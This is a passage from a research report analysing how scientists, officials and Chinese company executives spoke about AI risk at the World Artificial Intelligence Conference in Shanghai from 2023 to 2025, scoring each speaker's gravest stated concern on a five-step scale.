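Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, focused more on what to do about the risks. At the 2024 plenary he showed a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, where equal progress in both follows a 45-degree line. Zhou accepted short-term departures from the line but said that AI should not stay below it for long, with too little safety, or above it, which would hold back research and industry. He placed current AI well below the line because, he said, capability was growing exponentially while safety work was fragmented and usually came afterwards. China Daily reported him telling the conference that only 1 per cent of investment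 went to safety.

The graph has no agreed units, so nobody can measure whether a company is on the line. Zhou did describe how to move up the graph in three stages. Developers first align models with human preferences, then learn to intervene in a system and find the causes of its behaviour, and finally build systems that examine the effects and risks of their own actions. He thought most current work was still at the first stage.

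Zhou was careful about loss of control at that plenary. He introduced it as a theme of science fiction films, then said that the risks he had listed were starting to appear but were still mostly potential. He also cited the May 2023 open letter that compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The next day, at a smaller forum, he warned of potential loss of control without first referring to films. This may be a small sign that he was more careful at the larger event, though different people wrote the two accounts.

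Zhou's idea had official support a year later, when Huo cited it at the safety plenary as a leading Chinese example of thinking about advanced AI. Zhou also held a public dialogue with Hinton at the 2025 science plenary, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). By then, his laboratory and Concordia AI had published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines for dangers that include biological weapons, deceptive AI and self-replication. The laboratory tested 18 large models against these red lines. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the evaluations build on the best practice worldwide.

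### Former executives

People who used to run technology businesses are a useful comparison because they know the industry but no longer have an AI company to protect. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies, now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua. He spoke at the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, where Zhou spoke more plainly, which Concordia AI held at WAIC on 5 July 2024 (Concordia AI, 2024). Zhang's concerns included loss of control and existential risk from AGI, which puts him at step 4.

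He proposed different rules for different levels of risk, ways to identify AI-generated content, red lines for development and use, and better international communication. He also wanted 10 per cent of AI research and development to go to safety, about ten times Zhou's estimate of the current share. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported giving safety a third. Either figure would be hard for a serving chief executive to endorse in public because of the expense.

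Harry Shum, formerly the head of AI and research at Microsoft, was much milder in his conversation with Schmidt at the 2025 main forum. Both men wanted China and the United States to cooperate on keeping AI under human control. Shum suggested joint basic research and regular talks on specific topics, and named no danger above step 2. Schmidt called for red lines on matters such as weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. That is at least step 3, and step 4 if an AI that copies itself counts as out of control. Schmidt has some business interests, since he runs Relativity Space, but that company makes rockets.

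Leaving a company evidently doesn't make everyone sound alarmed. Zhang's case is also hard to interpret, because leaving Baidu, becoming an academic and speaking at a forum about the dangers of advanced AI could each explain what he said.

The forum's guest list is clearer evidence. Concordia AI's summary of the event names 26 speakers besides its own staff. None led a Chinese AI company, and the only one who worked for any AI company was Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at the American firm Hugging Face. In *AI Safety in China*, the people Concordia AI highlighted from its 2026 forum were again scholars, officials and the head of a state laboratory, among them Bengio, Xue and Zhou.

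### Did executives get a different subject?

The table lists the speakers in these sessions who are recorded as naming a danger at step 3 or 4. It starts in 2024 because no similar accounts exist for 2023. The 2024 list is longer mostly because Concordia AI summarized its forum that year speaker by speaker, so the difference doesn't mean that scientists worried less in 2025.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
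|---|---|---|
| Scientists and scholars | Andrew Yao: threat to human survival (4) <br> Gao Qiqi: loss of control (4) <br> Yang Yaodong: self-replication and self-improvement (4) <br> Dawn Song: agents that seek power (4) <br> Xiong Deyi: misalignment and catastrophic misuse (4) | Geoffrey Hinton: loss of control (4) <br> Zheng Nanning: self-improvement beyond human control (4) |
| Heads of state laboratories | Zhou Bowen: loss of control (4) | None reported |
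| Officials and heads of government institutes | None reported | Yu Xiaohui: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (3) |
| Former executives | Zhang Ya-Qin: loss of control and existential risk (4) | Eric Schmidt: weapons and self-replication (3 or 4) |
| Serving leaders of AI companies | None reported | None reported |

Most of the people in the table are Chinese, and Yu and Zhou run institutions close to the state. Organisers were clearly willing to let Chinese speakers discuss catastrophe in public, so a general ban on the subject cannot explain why company leaders are missing. Part of the explanation is that few executives were on the guest lists.

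Only a few company people discussed governance. I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) describes a forum on governing advanced AI that a Tsinghua institute held on 4 July 2024. On one panel, the political scientist Gao Qiqi named unemployment, disorder and loss of control as the major risks, and Liu Jiaqi, an expert at Huawei's strategic research institute, said that governance should safeguard development. Gu Dengchen, from Alibaba's policy and law research office, came closer to the subject of catastrophic risk when he called the alignment of large models a fundamental challenge for humanity, but he is not on record as saying what would happen if alignment failed.

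Liu and Gu were policy specialists, not company leaders, and the summary has only a few lines on each of them. Zhang Wang, a vice-president of SenseTime who chairs its AI ethics committee, counts as a company leader. In China Daily's report on the 2024 conference, he compares AI governance to a car's steering wheel and brakes because it can stop innovation from going the wrong way. He mentions no particular harm.

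Three cases are limited evidence, but they count against the simplest version of the division of labour, in which executives avoided grave risks only because organisers gave them other topics. If that were true, company speakers who were asked about governance should have sounded more like the academics beside them than they did. Their employers' interests may have made them cautious about what they said, or they may have been less worried.

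Companies themselves also chose product topics. SenseTime announced that its 2025 forum on large models would discuss "current challenges" and the road to commercialisation (SenseTime, *Forging the Future with Large Models*, 2025). The agenda included a roundtable on the evolution of large model technology, hosted by SenseTime's chief scientist, with speakers from three prominent Chinese developers, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu. Organisers also did not keep companies away from governance events. Tsinghua held its 2025 governance forum at Alibaba's riverside site in Xuhui (I-AIIG, *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"*, 2025).

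Both kinds of speaker appeared at the 2025 main forum. Hinton and Zheng warned about losing control of AI, while according to Song and Chen, Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, spoke about affordable AI in the hands of many companies. Their article omits Zheng's warning, so it is only weak evidence that Yan gave no warning himself. At least one Chinese founder endorsed a step 4 warning in Shanghai that month. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the Shanghai Consensus at an expert meeting held alongside the conference, not on a WAIC stage.

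## Company leaders' speeches in 2023

The 2023 conference came before the Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan, so it is the baseline for judging whether company leaders later grew bolder. Most Chinese executives on record that July talked about selling AI to industry, and none named a danger above step 2 (privacy and compliance). Elon Musk gave the gravest warning, telling the opening ceremony by video that machines more capable than people would carry risks.

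### Models for industry

ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and Chinese companies were hurrying to show that they had something similar. More than 30 large models were due to appear at the conference, according to a preview in Wen Hui Bao (2023), a Shanghai daily.

Hu Houkun, Huawei's rotating chairman, argued in his opening speech that these models should serve particular industries. He borrowed an old Chinese ideal of self-improvement, reading ten thousand books and travelling ten thousand miles. He compared the reading to developers training a model on huge amounts of data, and the travelling to companies adapting it to real work. One of Huawei's own examples was a model trained on decades of weather records that could forecast a week of global weather in seconds. Wen Hui Bao, Wang and the Shanghai Information Office all covered the speech, and none of them reports Hu naming a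 risk, so he scores 0. This score is more certain than most because three accounts agree.

Tang Daosheng (Dowson Tong), who runs Tencent's cloud business, said more about what could go wrong. In a keynote on the first day, he said that a general-purpose model could solve 70 to 80 per cent of problems across a hundred situations but might not fully meet a company's needs in any one of them. He said the remaining answers were prone to error and could cause confusion. He proposed that each company build its own model on top of one designed for its industry.

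A week later, Tencent published an edited English text of the speech, *How Advanced AI and Large Industry Models Can Benefit Businesses* (Tong, 2023). In it, Tong attributes the errors to general models' public training material, which may contain mistakes and biases. He also warns that sensitive company data could leak during training, tells businesses to comply with regulations and protect privacy, and acknowledges challenges around "human development, ethics and education". This puts him at step 2. But the text also includes comments he had made before, so he may not have said all of this in Shanghai. The newspaper account alone would support only step 1.

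The risks of errors and leaks that Tong described also gave customers a reason to buy Tencent's newly launched service for building custom models, which offered encryption, access controls and the option of running a model on the customer's own systems. Executives hardly need official permission to mention such risks. Chinese regulators gave them another reason to stress compliance by issuing rules on generative AI that same month.

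Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, made a similar pitch. He compared Baidu to a chip foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Baidu would supply the computing power, data and large model, and make custom models for customers who could not afford to build their own. He also said that the latest version of Baidu's Ernie model performed 50 per cent better, according to Xinmin Weekly (2023). Neither account of his remarks mentions a danger.

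SenseTime held its own forum on 7 July to launch updates to its models. Xu Li, the chairman and chief executive, said that large models had set off a new technological revolution and an "explosive" growth in demand from industry, and that SenseTime wanted to make them cheaper and easier to use. His quoted remarks in SenseTime's release do not mention risk. In an English article that September, China Daily (2023) translated "explosive" as the milder "significant".

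He Xiaodong, a vice-president of the online retailer JD.com, played a video of himself being interviewed about AI, then revealed that both he and the host in it were computer-generated. Five minutes of footage was enough, he said, to copy a person's face, expressions, accent and tone of voice. A fraudster could use the same technique, but as far as the press reported, he did not raise that risk, and Wen Hui Bao presents the technique purely as an impressive product.

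At a smaller forum for women in AI, Yang Hua, a director and deputy general manager of the AI company CloudWalk, said that the technology would certainly take away some familiar jobs but would also create opportunities, and that people panic at the start of every wave of new technology. She expected repetitive and boring work to disappear. She gets a 2 because the scale has no separate step for unemployment, so it counts here as an ordinary policy concern.

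The available coverage quotes no leader of Alibaba or iFlytek. Alibaba's Tongyi model was on the list of exhibits, and visitors crowded around iFlytek's stand to question its model, but these details don't show how either company's leaders saw risk.

### General intelligence as a distant goal

The newspaper Wen Hui Bao described two camps in the industry. One thought the excitement over ChatGPT might have opened a route to AGI, and the other thought it was too early to talk about AGI and that AI would prove useful in specific applications. The newspaper placed most of the first day's speakers in the second camp. According to a caption in Xinmin Weekly, experts forecast that AGI would arrive around 2050.

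AGI was still an acceptable ambition, and both the organisers and SenseTime made it part of a plan for industrial growth. The organisers gave the title "Towards AGI" to one of two special exhibitions, on planning clusters of future industries. In its release, SenseTime describes its combination of large models and computing infrastructure as its "AGI strategy". The phrase comes from the company's description, not from Xu's quoted remarks, and the release doesn't link it to any danger.

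Yang Zhilin spoke at the opening as founder of the recently established Moonshot AI and as an assistant professor at Tsinghua. He said that many problems with large models remained unsolved and that researchers should look for what they had in common instead of tackling them one at a time, according to Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023). He gave memory as an example. A model can follow the context during a conversation but loses it afterward, and Yang wondered whether AI could have something like a collective memory. He was describing a research opportunity more than a fault that might hurt a user, so he scores 0. Neither account reports him giving a view on AGI.

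Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime and a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, joked about the fear that machines would overtake people. His opening keynote, "Hello, Shanghai", was mostly about his team's research, including a prize-winning paper and a three-dimensional model of a city. He also told the audience that he liked to listen to *xiangsheng*, a traditional form of comic dialogue, before bed. While listening, he would ask himself how a machine could ever surpass such an interesting soul, and he didn't believe one could. He scores 0 because he raised the danger only to dismiss it.

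### Musk's warning

Musk spent much of his short speech on cars and robots. He predicted that Tesla might achieve full self-driving later that year and that robots would one day outnumber people. He added that people must take great care to make sure robots benefit humanity.

His larger argument was that digital computation was growing explosively while the capacity of human brains was not, so human intelligence would make up a smaller and smaller share of all the thinking done on Earth. He called this one of the most profound changes people had ever lived through and, according to Huanqiu, described the present as the most critical period for human civilisation.

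Musk then distinguished AGI from the AI in Tesla's cars and robots. He defined AGI as a computer intelligence smarter than all humans, a more demanding definition than most. According to Wen Hui Bao, he asked the audience to imagine tens of thousands or even millions of advanced computers with this kind of intelligence. He said such a "superintelligence" would be more capable than people and carry risks, so governments needed to oversee it.

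His remark about "some chance of a negative future" is too vague to score alone, but this fuller account makes a 4 reasonable. Although he didn't describe people losing control or dying, the danger he had in mind came from machines more capable than everyone, which doesn't fit any lower step on the scale.

A Shanghai newspaper printed this warning the next day, though its headline was about Musk's faith in China's future in AI. The Star's *Elon Musk lauds China’s AI prowess while warning of tech’s dangers* (2023) gave the praise and the warning equal prominence.

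### LeCun on guardrails and open source

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also appeared at the opening by video, in conversation with Yu Kai, founder and chief executive of the Chinese chip company Horizon Robotics. According to Yicai Global (2023), they discussed AGI and future standards. LeCun denied that general AI existed, arguing that all intelligence is specialised.

LeCun thought that AI needed built-in limits. He said developers should give a system goals and something like a nature, for example by requiring it to be honest, to obey and not to hurt people. If it broke these rules, it should receive a signal resembling fear or pain. Because this would be technically difficult, he proposed starting with an AI about as clever as a mouse, keeping it in a closed test environment and learning how to train it to behave well. Researchers could then raise its abilities step by step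 towards the human level.

LeCun's safety proposal is more detailed than any on record from the Chinese executives. It implies that a system without such limits might deceive or harm people, but he treated this as an engineering problem to solve along the way and gave no sign of fearing that people would lose control. He scores 2 under this reference's rule for calls for controllable AI.

LeCun also said that open source, in which developers publish their models for anyone to use and change, was the only way to make AI platforms safe, beneficial and useful. Huanqiu reports this conclusion but not his reasons. The usual argument is that many outsiders can inspect an open model and fix its faults. But anyone who downloads such a model can also retrain it and remove its guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with the other half of LeCun's advice. His claim suited the opening, where the Shanghai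 AI Laboratory and SenseTime launched a set of models with open-source development tools. None of the accounts reports what Yu Kai said in reply.

### The baseline

| Speaker | Session | Subject | Gravest risk reported | On AGI | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Houkun, Huawei | Opening | Models for industry and science | None | None reported | 0 |
| Tang Xiao'ou, SenseTime | Opening | His team's research | None | Doubted that machines could surpass people | 0 |
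| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | Opening | Unsolved problems in large models | None | None reported | 0 |
| Yu Kai, Horizon Robotics | Opening, by video | AGI and standards, with LeCun | No remarks reported | No remarks reported | Not scored |
| Tang Daosheng (Dowson Tong), Tencent | First-day keynote | Custom models for businesses | Data leaks, privacy and ethics | None reported | 2 |
| Wang Haifeng, Baidu | First day | Custom models for businesses | None | None reported | 0 |
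| He Xiaodong, JD.com | First day | Digital copies of people | None | None reported | 0 |
| Yang Hua, CloudWalk | Forum for women in AI | Jobs | Loss of some jobs | None reported | 2 |
| Xu Li, SenseTime | Company forum | New models and lower costs | None | None in his quoted remarks | 0 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Opening, by video | Robots, cars and superintelligence | Machines more capable than people | Smarter than all humans; needs oversight | 4 |
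| Yann LeCun, Meta | Opening, by video | Guardrails and open source | AI that is dishonest or harms people | Does not exist; all intelligence is specialised | 2 |
| Hou Yang, Microsoft | Opening | AI in office software | Fairness, privacy and reliability | None reported | 2 |
| David Holz, Midjourney | First day | AI as an extension of the user's mind | None | Not coming soon | 0 |

Chinese company leaders already reached step 2 in 2023, so more talk of privacy, ethics or compliance in later years would not make their remarks more serious. For that, a leader would have to mention severe misuse or loss of control.

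### Why Musk went further

Catastrophic risk was evidently an allowed subject on the opening stage. The organisers also knew what Musk might say, because he had given a similar warning at WAIC in 2019 in a debate with Jack Ma. "Soon we will be far surpassed in every single way," he said then (TechNode, 2019). Both speeches came before the governance texts of 2024 and 2025, so at least one foreign executive didn't need those texts to speak freely.

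Musk was an unusually welcome guest. Tesla's Shanghai factory made more than half of the company's cars, and senior officials, including the foreign minister, had received him in May. *Elon Musk says he has faith in China's ability to develop AI* (Qu and Cao, 2023) notes that his speech did not address the effect of American restrictions on chip exports to China, which would have been a much more awkward subject for his hosts. According to Butts (2023), Musk later told two members of the US Congress that he had discussed AI oversight with leaders in China and elsewhere and found "strong agreement". This is only Musk's account, but it suggests he had little reason to expect trouble. A Chinese founder giving the same speech would have been calling for regulation in front of officials with power over the founder's own company.

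The other foreign speakers scored no higher than the Chinese ones, so nationality explains less than the contrast with Musk suggests. Hou Yang, who heads Microsoft in China, listed principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, said that people who think too much about the dangers may miss many opportunities. One likely reason Musk differed from nearly everyone else on the programme is that his warning did little harm to the products he was there to promote. He told the audience that AGI was not Tesla's current field, while most of the other speakers were selling large models or services built on them.

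Many speakers may also have seen nothing to warn about, perhaps because they thought AGI was decades away. The 2023 record doesn't show whether executives who gave cheerful speeches about industrial models had no concerns or were cautious about voicing them.

Chinese scientists had less commercial interest in AI than company leaders, but they were not noticeably bolder about its risks that year. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua complained that ChatGPT kept producing made-up lyrics to his university's song even after he had given it the right ones. CGTN's *Developing trustworthy and responsible AI essential* (2023) reports that He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for secure data, accountable systems and algorithms that people can interpret. These remarks score 1 and 2 respectively.

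At the 2023 opening, Andrew Yao talked about robots that could see, hear and teach themselves new skills, and about an algorithm that cut their training from months to hours. On the opening day of the 2024 conference, he spoke of a threat to human survival. He had moved from step 0 to step 4 in a year, though much of the difference may be because the 2024 session was about governance.

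## Company leaders' speeches in 2024

The Chinese company leaders who spoke at WAIC in 2024 hardly mentioned serious dangers, even though the premier opened the conference and its title now included the word "governance". They talked mainly about getting businesses to use AI models. In the surviving accounts, the worst problem any Chinese chief executive raised was that the models give false answers. Only one Chinese company leader went as far as step 2 (misuse, privacy, ethics and compliance), and his job included chairing an ethics committee.

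The programme largely kept governance and business apart. Gao and colleagues name only two serving business leaders, the investors Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone and Joshua Cooper Ramo, at the opening-day plenary where Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen discussed risk. Schwarzman discussed investment risk rather than risk from AI, saying that successful investors always watch for what could go wrong and that AI was helping them do it. Industry had its own plenary. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) reports 100 large models unveiled that week and 24 industrial projects worth over 40 billion yuan.

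### Robin Li on applications

Robin Li, the founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, gave the best-documented company speech of the year. He told the industry plenary that foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build products, are worthless without applications. Digitimes (2024) quotes his complaint about hype: "Shocking announcements today, epic updates tomorrow—but where are the practical applications?" According to Wen Hui Bao (2024), Li said the "war of a hundred models" had helped China catch up with the best foreign systems but had also wasted a huge amount of computing power.

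He gave practical examples, saying that a courier company using Baidu's model had cut the time to place an order from over three minutes to 19 seconds, and that AI was writing about 30 per cent of Baidu's own code. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech, Baidu's* (Liu, 2024) also reports that the Ernie model has 500 million daily users, up from 200 million two months before. Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024), a longer account, gives the same figures as daily calls to the model, which is much more plausible because one customer can make thousands of calls.

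Li was most optimistic about AI agents. He said that anyone who could describe a workflow in plain language and supply some specialist knowledge could make a useful one, and he expected millions of them in medicine, finance, farming and other fields. In the accounts of his speech, he discussed agents only as products. The next day, at Concordia AI's forum, the Berkeley professor Dawn Song called for early detection of agents that seek power.

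Li also criticised open models. A company that downloads one gets only a set of parameters, he said, and must still do the fine-tuning and "security alignment" itself. That phrase is the only reference to safety in any of these accounts, and Li used it to describe extra work for the customer. He accepted that open models were useful for research and teaching, but said closed models, the kind Baidu sold, were better for a business under competitive pressure.

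None of the accounts reports Li making a much more serious argument, that criminals can strip an open model of its guardrails. Because that argument would have helped Baidu against its rivals, a commercial motive to stay quiet about danger can't fully explain its absence. He may not have taken the danger seriously, or he may have thought it unwise to raise. The accounts don't report him discussing AGI either, although he had done so in Paris that May. He scores 0 because wasted computing power is a drawback of competition, not a danger from AI.

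### The price war

Chinese model makers were in the middle of a price war that summer. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had sharply cut the price of its Doubao model in May, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had followed. Caixin's *China's AI Models Struggle to Bring Transformative Use, Executive Says* (2024) reports that the companies were trying less to lead the industry than to win users for their cloud businesses, which rent out computing power. Baidu announced big cuts to two versions of Ernie on 5 July, the day after Li's speech. A source at Baidu expected the war to last at least another year. (That forecast, like several of the remarks by executives below, comes from the AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes with the article, so it deserves a little less trust than the reporters' own text.)

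Low prices gave executives a good reason to talk about applications. If customers can get similar models for almost nothing, a company earns little from the model itself. It earns more when customers run the model often enough to need a lot of computing power, which they will do only once they have found a use for it.

Li's message predated the price war, which made it more urgent. In November 2023, six months before ByteDance's price cut, he compared large models to operating systems and said that developers should build their applications on a limited number of them, according to Fortune (2023). Yicai Global's *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* describes an internal speech in April 2024 in which he made a similar case against open models.

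Executives at other companies said much the same as Li. In China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024), Wu Yunsheng, a vice-president of Tencent Cloud, called the creation of a model "only the starting point" and its use in industry the goal. Jiang Jie, a vice-president of Tencent, expected general models to become infrastructure like water and electricity. Hu Shiwei, co-founder and president of the AI company 4Paradigm, agreed, and said his company's models were helping banks spot fraudulent transactions. None of the three named a risk from AI, so all score 0.

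Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, said that China had to abandon the belief that it could not lead in AI without the most advanced chips. He proposed moving computing work from phones and other devices to the cloud over fibre and wireless networks. Meng Pu, the chairman of the chip maker Qualcomm in China, wanted to move some work from the cloud to devices. He predicted that shifting 20 per cent of generative AI onto devices would save 16 billion dollars' worth of computing resources by 2028. Each man was recommending what his company sells. Zhang feared that China would fall behind, which is a strategic risk but not a danger from AI, so he scores 0.

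The price war explains why executives talked about applications, but it explains their silence on danger less well. When products are similar and cheap, a company can also try to stand out by promising a safer one, as Tencent did in 2023.

### False answers

Yan Junjie, the founder and chief executive of MiniMax, was unusually frank about the quality of Chinese models. *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax* (Sun, 2024) reports that he put their error rates at 60 to 70 per cent, against 30 to 40 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. He called this the most critical problem and hoped to bring the rate down to single digits within six months to a year. Caixin's digest gives a target of about 3 per cent. Neither account explains which tasks the figures cover, so they are better evidence of Yan's priorities than of how often a model was wrong. They are also hard to reconcile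 with the advertising of SenseTime, where Yan had been a vice-president, which presented its April model as the first in China on a par with GPT-4 (SenseTime, 2024).

He Zhengyu, the chief technology officer of the financial technology company Ant Group, proposed combining models with knowledge graphs as a remedy for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug, the illness it treats and the other drugs it reacts with. A model can look up these links before it answers, so it relies less on predicting which words are likely to come next. According to Caixin's digest, this matters most in complex fields such as finance and medicine. The method depends on somebody putting correct facts into the database and keeping them up to date.

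False answers are at step 1, even though one about a drug could kill someone, because the scale sorts remarks by the kind of danger and a false answer is a product fault. The system has failed to do what its maker intended, people can notice and correct the mistake, and the maker has strong commercial reasons to fix it. At steps 3 and 4, the danger comes from systems that work well, either for an attacker or against the people who are supposed to control them. Fewer errors could make those dangers worse, because a model that is wrong most of the time is little help to someone building a weapon.

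Yan listed even alignment as a way to reduce the error rate, along with more efficient training and new network designs. Yan and He Zhengyu both score 1.

Xu Li, SenseTime's chairman and chief executive, gave another reason for modest expectations. According to Caixin's digest, he said that Chinese models work mainly as memory devices and struggle to support applications for particular industries such as banking. He sounds more hopeful in the longer account by Gao and colleagues. There he says he had long felt that AI, despite the excitement about chatbots and video, had not reached its "super moment" because it had not yet changed any industry from within. He began to think the moment might have come when his old schoolteacher kept asking him how to use AI to write messages and make greeting pictures for a group of retired friends.

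Xu's comparison with memory devices was partly a joke, but he did think that models had mostly memorised facts, and that what little intelligence they had came from chains of reasoning in the text people had put online. He thought developers would need more examples of advanced reasoning, including artificial ones, to improve the models. He also wanted models to respond faster and be easier to control.

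Xu used "controllability" to mean that a tool's makers know where it does badly, even if the tool isn't very good. This is a sensible engineering standard, but it doesn't concern systems escaping human control. This definition puts him at step 1.

Jing Xiandong, Ant's chairman and chief executive, described similar weaknesses. He said general models lacked specialist knowledge, could not handle complex decisions, and could converse but not work effectively with others. He recommended specialised agents, which Ant was developing with partners. He scores 0, as Moonshot's Yang Zhilin did in 2023, because he described what models could not yet do rather than a fault that might hurt a user.

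Executives who thought this poorly of their own models had little reason to warn about catastrophe. Their silence may have been perfectly sincere.

### AGI as a goal

Two executives spoke in favour of machines becoming more like people. One was Xu Peng, a vice-president of Ant, who told China Daily that native multimodality was the "right path to achieving artificial general intelligence". He meant that developers should train a single model on text, images, audio and video together, so that it could interact as people do. He didn't define AGI any further.

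Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, went further, saying that large models gave machines a new, human-like ability to think and that the aim was not just to make them better tools. Someone worried about loss of control might well describe the problem the same way, since a thinking machine, unlike a tool, might have aims of its own. Zhang instead drew a conclusion about products, that models should learn to handle several kinds of data because people do. Both he and Xu Peng score 0.

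These accounts quote no serving leader of StepFun, 01.AI or Alibaba, though their leaders may have spoken at sessions that got less coverage. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, came closest to giving an Alibaba view, but he doesn't count as a company leader here because he was by then directing Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed institute. He too talked about industry, arguing that applications fell short of what existing models allowed, models fell short of available computing power, and computing power fell short of available energy.

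### Company ethics and policy staff

SenseTime sent a different person to discuss governance. Zhang Wang, the vice-president who chairs its ethics committee, compared governance to a steering wheel and brakes and said it "should adapt to technological innovations", China Daily reports. He could have meant that regulators should keep their rules up to date, or that rules should not get in companies' way. Either would suit a company, but the comparison to brakes suggests the first meaning.

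In Gong's report, Zhang offers a principle of "balanced development", which combines safe and controllable technology, a people-centred approach and sustainability. He also says a crucial goal of ethical governance is to use AI for the inclusive development of society. Nearly all of this was already official language, and the Shanghai Declaration, published the same week, covers every item. Zhang scores 2.

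The other company staff with a policy role were only slightly bolder. Gu Dengchen of Alibaba called alignment a fundamental challenge for humanity, but scores 2 because he is not on record as naming a consequence. A reader who thinks "alignment" implies loss of control could give him a 4. Liu Jiaqi of Huawei wanted governance to safeguard development but named no risk, and scores 0. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who spoke at Concordia AI's forum, also scores 2. She argued that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can improve the data and review the research, and she thought that safety and innovation could advance together.

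People who worked on ethics or policy talked about general ethics, a somewhat weightier subject than the false answers Chinese chief executives talked about. Evidently the ethics and policy people either weren't free to discuss catastrophe or didn't want to. Zhang Ya-Qin, the former president of Baidu, did mention loss of control and existential risk, at the same forum as Solaiman.

Sassine Ghazi, chief executive of the American chip-design software company Synopsys, called for countries to work together so that companies deploy AI responsibly. His statement rates a 2 and was far milder than Elon Musk's warning the year before.

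### More safety words, no graver risks

| Speaker | Session | Subject | Gravest risk reported | On AGI | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | Industry plenary | Applications and agents | None | None reported | 0 |
| Xu Li, SenseTime | Opening-day keynote | AI's effect on industries | Tools with unknown weaknesses | None reported | 1 |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Roundtable | Error rates and prices | False answers | None reported | 1 |
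| He Zhengyu, Ant Group | Not named | Knowledge graphs | False answers | None reported | 1 |
| Jing Xiandong, Ant Group | Not named | Specialised agents | None | None reported | 0 |
| Xu Peng, Ant Group | Not named | Multimodal models | None | Multimodality is the right path to it | 0 |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Not named | Human-like models | None | Wants machines that think | 0 |
| Zhang Ping'an, Huawei | Not named | Computing power | None | None reported | 0 |
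| Wu Yunsheng, Tencent | Not named | Uses in industry | None | None reported | 0 |
| Jiang Jie, Tencent | Not named | Models as infrastructure | None | None reported | 0 |
| Hu Shiwei, 4Paradigm | Not named | Models as infrastructure | None | None reported | 0 |
| Zhang Wang, SenseTime (ethics chair) | Not named | Governance | Innovation going the wrong way | None reported | 2 |
| Gu Dengchen, Alibaba (policy staff) | Tsinghua governance forum | Alignment | Alignment as a challenge for humanity | None reported | 2 |
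| Liu Jiaqi, Huawei (policy staff) | Tsinghua governance forum | Governance | None | None reported | 0 |
| Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys | Not named | International cooperation | Irresponsible use of AI | None reported | 2 |
| Meng Pu, Qualcomm China | Not named | AI on devices | None | None reported | 0 |
| Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face (policy staff) | Concordia AI forum | Openness and safety | No specific harm | None reported | 2 |

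Twelve of these speakers were serving leaders of Chinese companies. Eight of them scored 0, three scored 1 and one scored 2. Of the eight Chinese leaders scored in 2023, six got 0 and two got 2. The highest score was the same in both years, but the samples are small and depend on what journalists chose to print.

Safety received more attention at the conference as a whole. A reporter for CGTN (2024) said this was the first WAIC to emphasise it, and Shine's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024) lists forums on subjects from legislation to value alignment. Some of this vocabulary also appeared in the executives' speeches, but none of them mentioned a grave risk. Robin Li treated alignment as a chore for people who use open models, Yan treated it as a way to reduce errors, and Xu Li wanted controllable models because they make better tools.

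Chinese regulation also gave companies reasons to discuss ordinary harms. Concordia AI reports that developers registered 238 generative AI services with the government in 2024, under rules that require testing for problems such as prohibited content and discrimination. The chief executives said less about these step 2 subjects in 2024 than Tang had in 2023.

This result weakens the permission claim, because official attention rose more between 2023 and 2024 than between 2024 and 2025. The Declaration came out on the day many of these leaders spoke, too late to influence their prepared remarks. But they had known for months that governance would be the theme, and in his initiative the previous October, Xi had asked developers to keep AI under human control.

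Only Xu Li appears in both years' tables. His score rose from 0 to 1, but this small change may be due to a difference in sources. His 2023 score is based on SenseTime's own press release, and a company is less likely than a newspaper to print its chief executive's joke that AI models have mostly just memorised things.

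## Company leaders' speeches in 2025, with 2026 as a check

At the 2025 conference, one Chinese founder told the main forum that AGI would become a reality, but no Chinese company leader on record there named a danger graver than the ones executives had raised in 2023. The record covers fewer leaders than in 2024, but two of the speeches are much better documented. MiniMax and SenseTime published English texts of their chief executives' speeches at the main forum, so readers don't have to rely on the quotations a journalist chose, though the companies could have edited or mistranslated the texts.

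### Yan Junjie's keynote

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, spoke after Geoffrey Hinton at the main forum. In the company's transcript, *MiniMax CEO Keynote at WAIC 2025* (MiniMax, 2025), Yan mentioned Hinton once, recalling that he himself was among China's first doctoral students of deep learning when Hinton began designing AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Yan did not respond to Hinton's warning about losing control of AI.

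Yan began by describing AI as a source of productivity. He had once thought of building an app to follow AI news, then found that an AI agent could do the job better. He also described AI as a source of creativity, with examples that would please a Shanghai audience, such as new versions of Haibao, the mascot of the city's 2010 World Expo. He said a good animated video of Labubu, a popular toy, used to take up to two months to make and could cost millions, but MiniMax's video model, Hailuo, could now make one within a day. Users had generated over 300 million videos with Hailuo in six months. Yan presented this number purely as a success and didn't mention fake videos.

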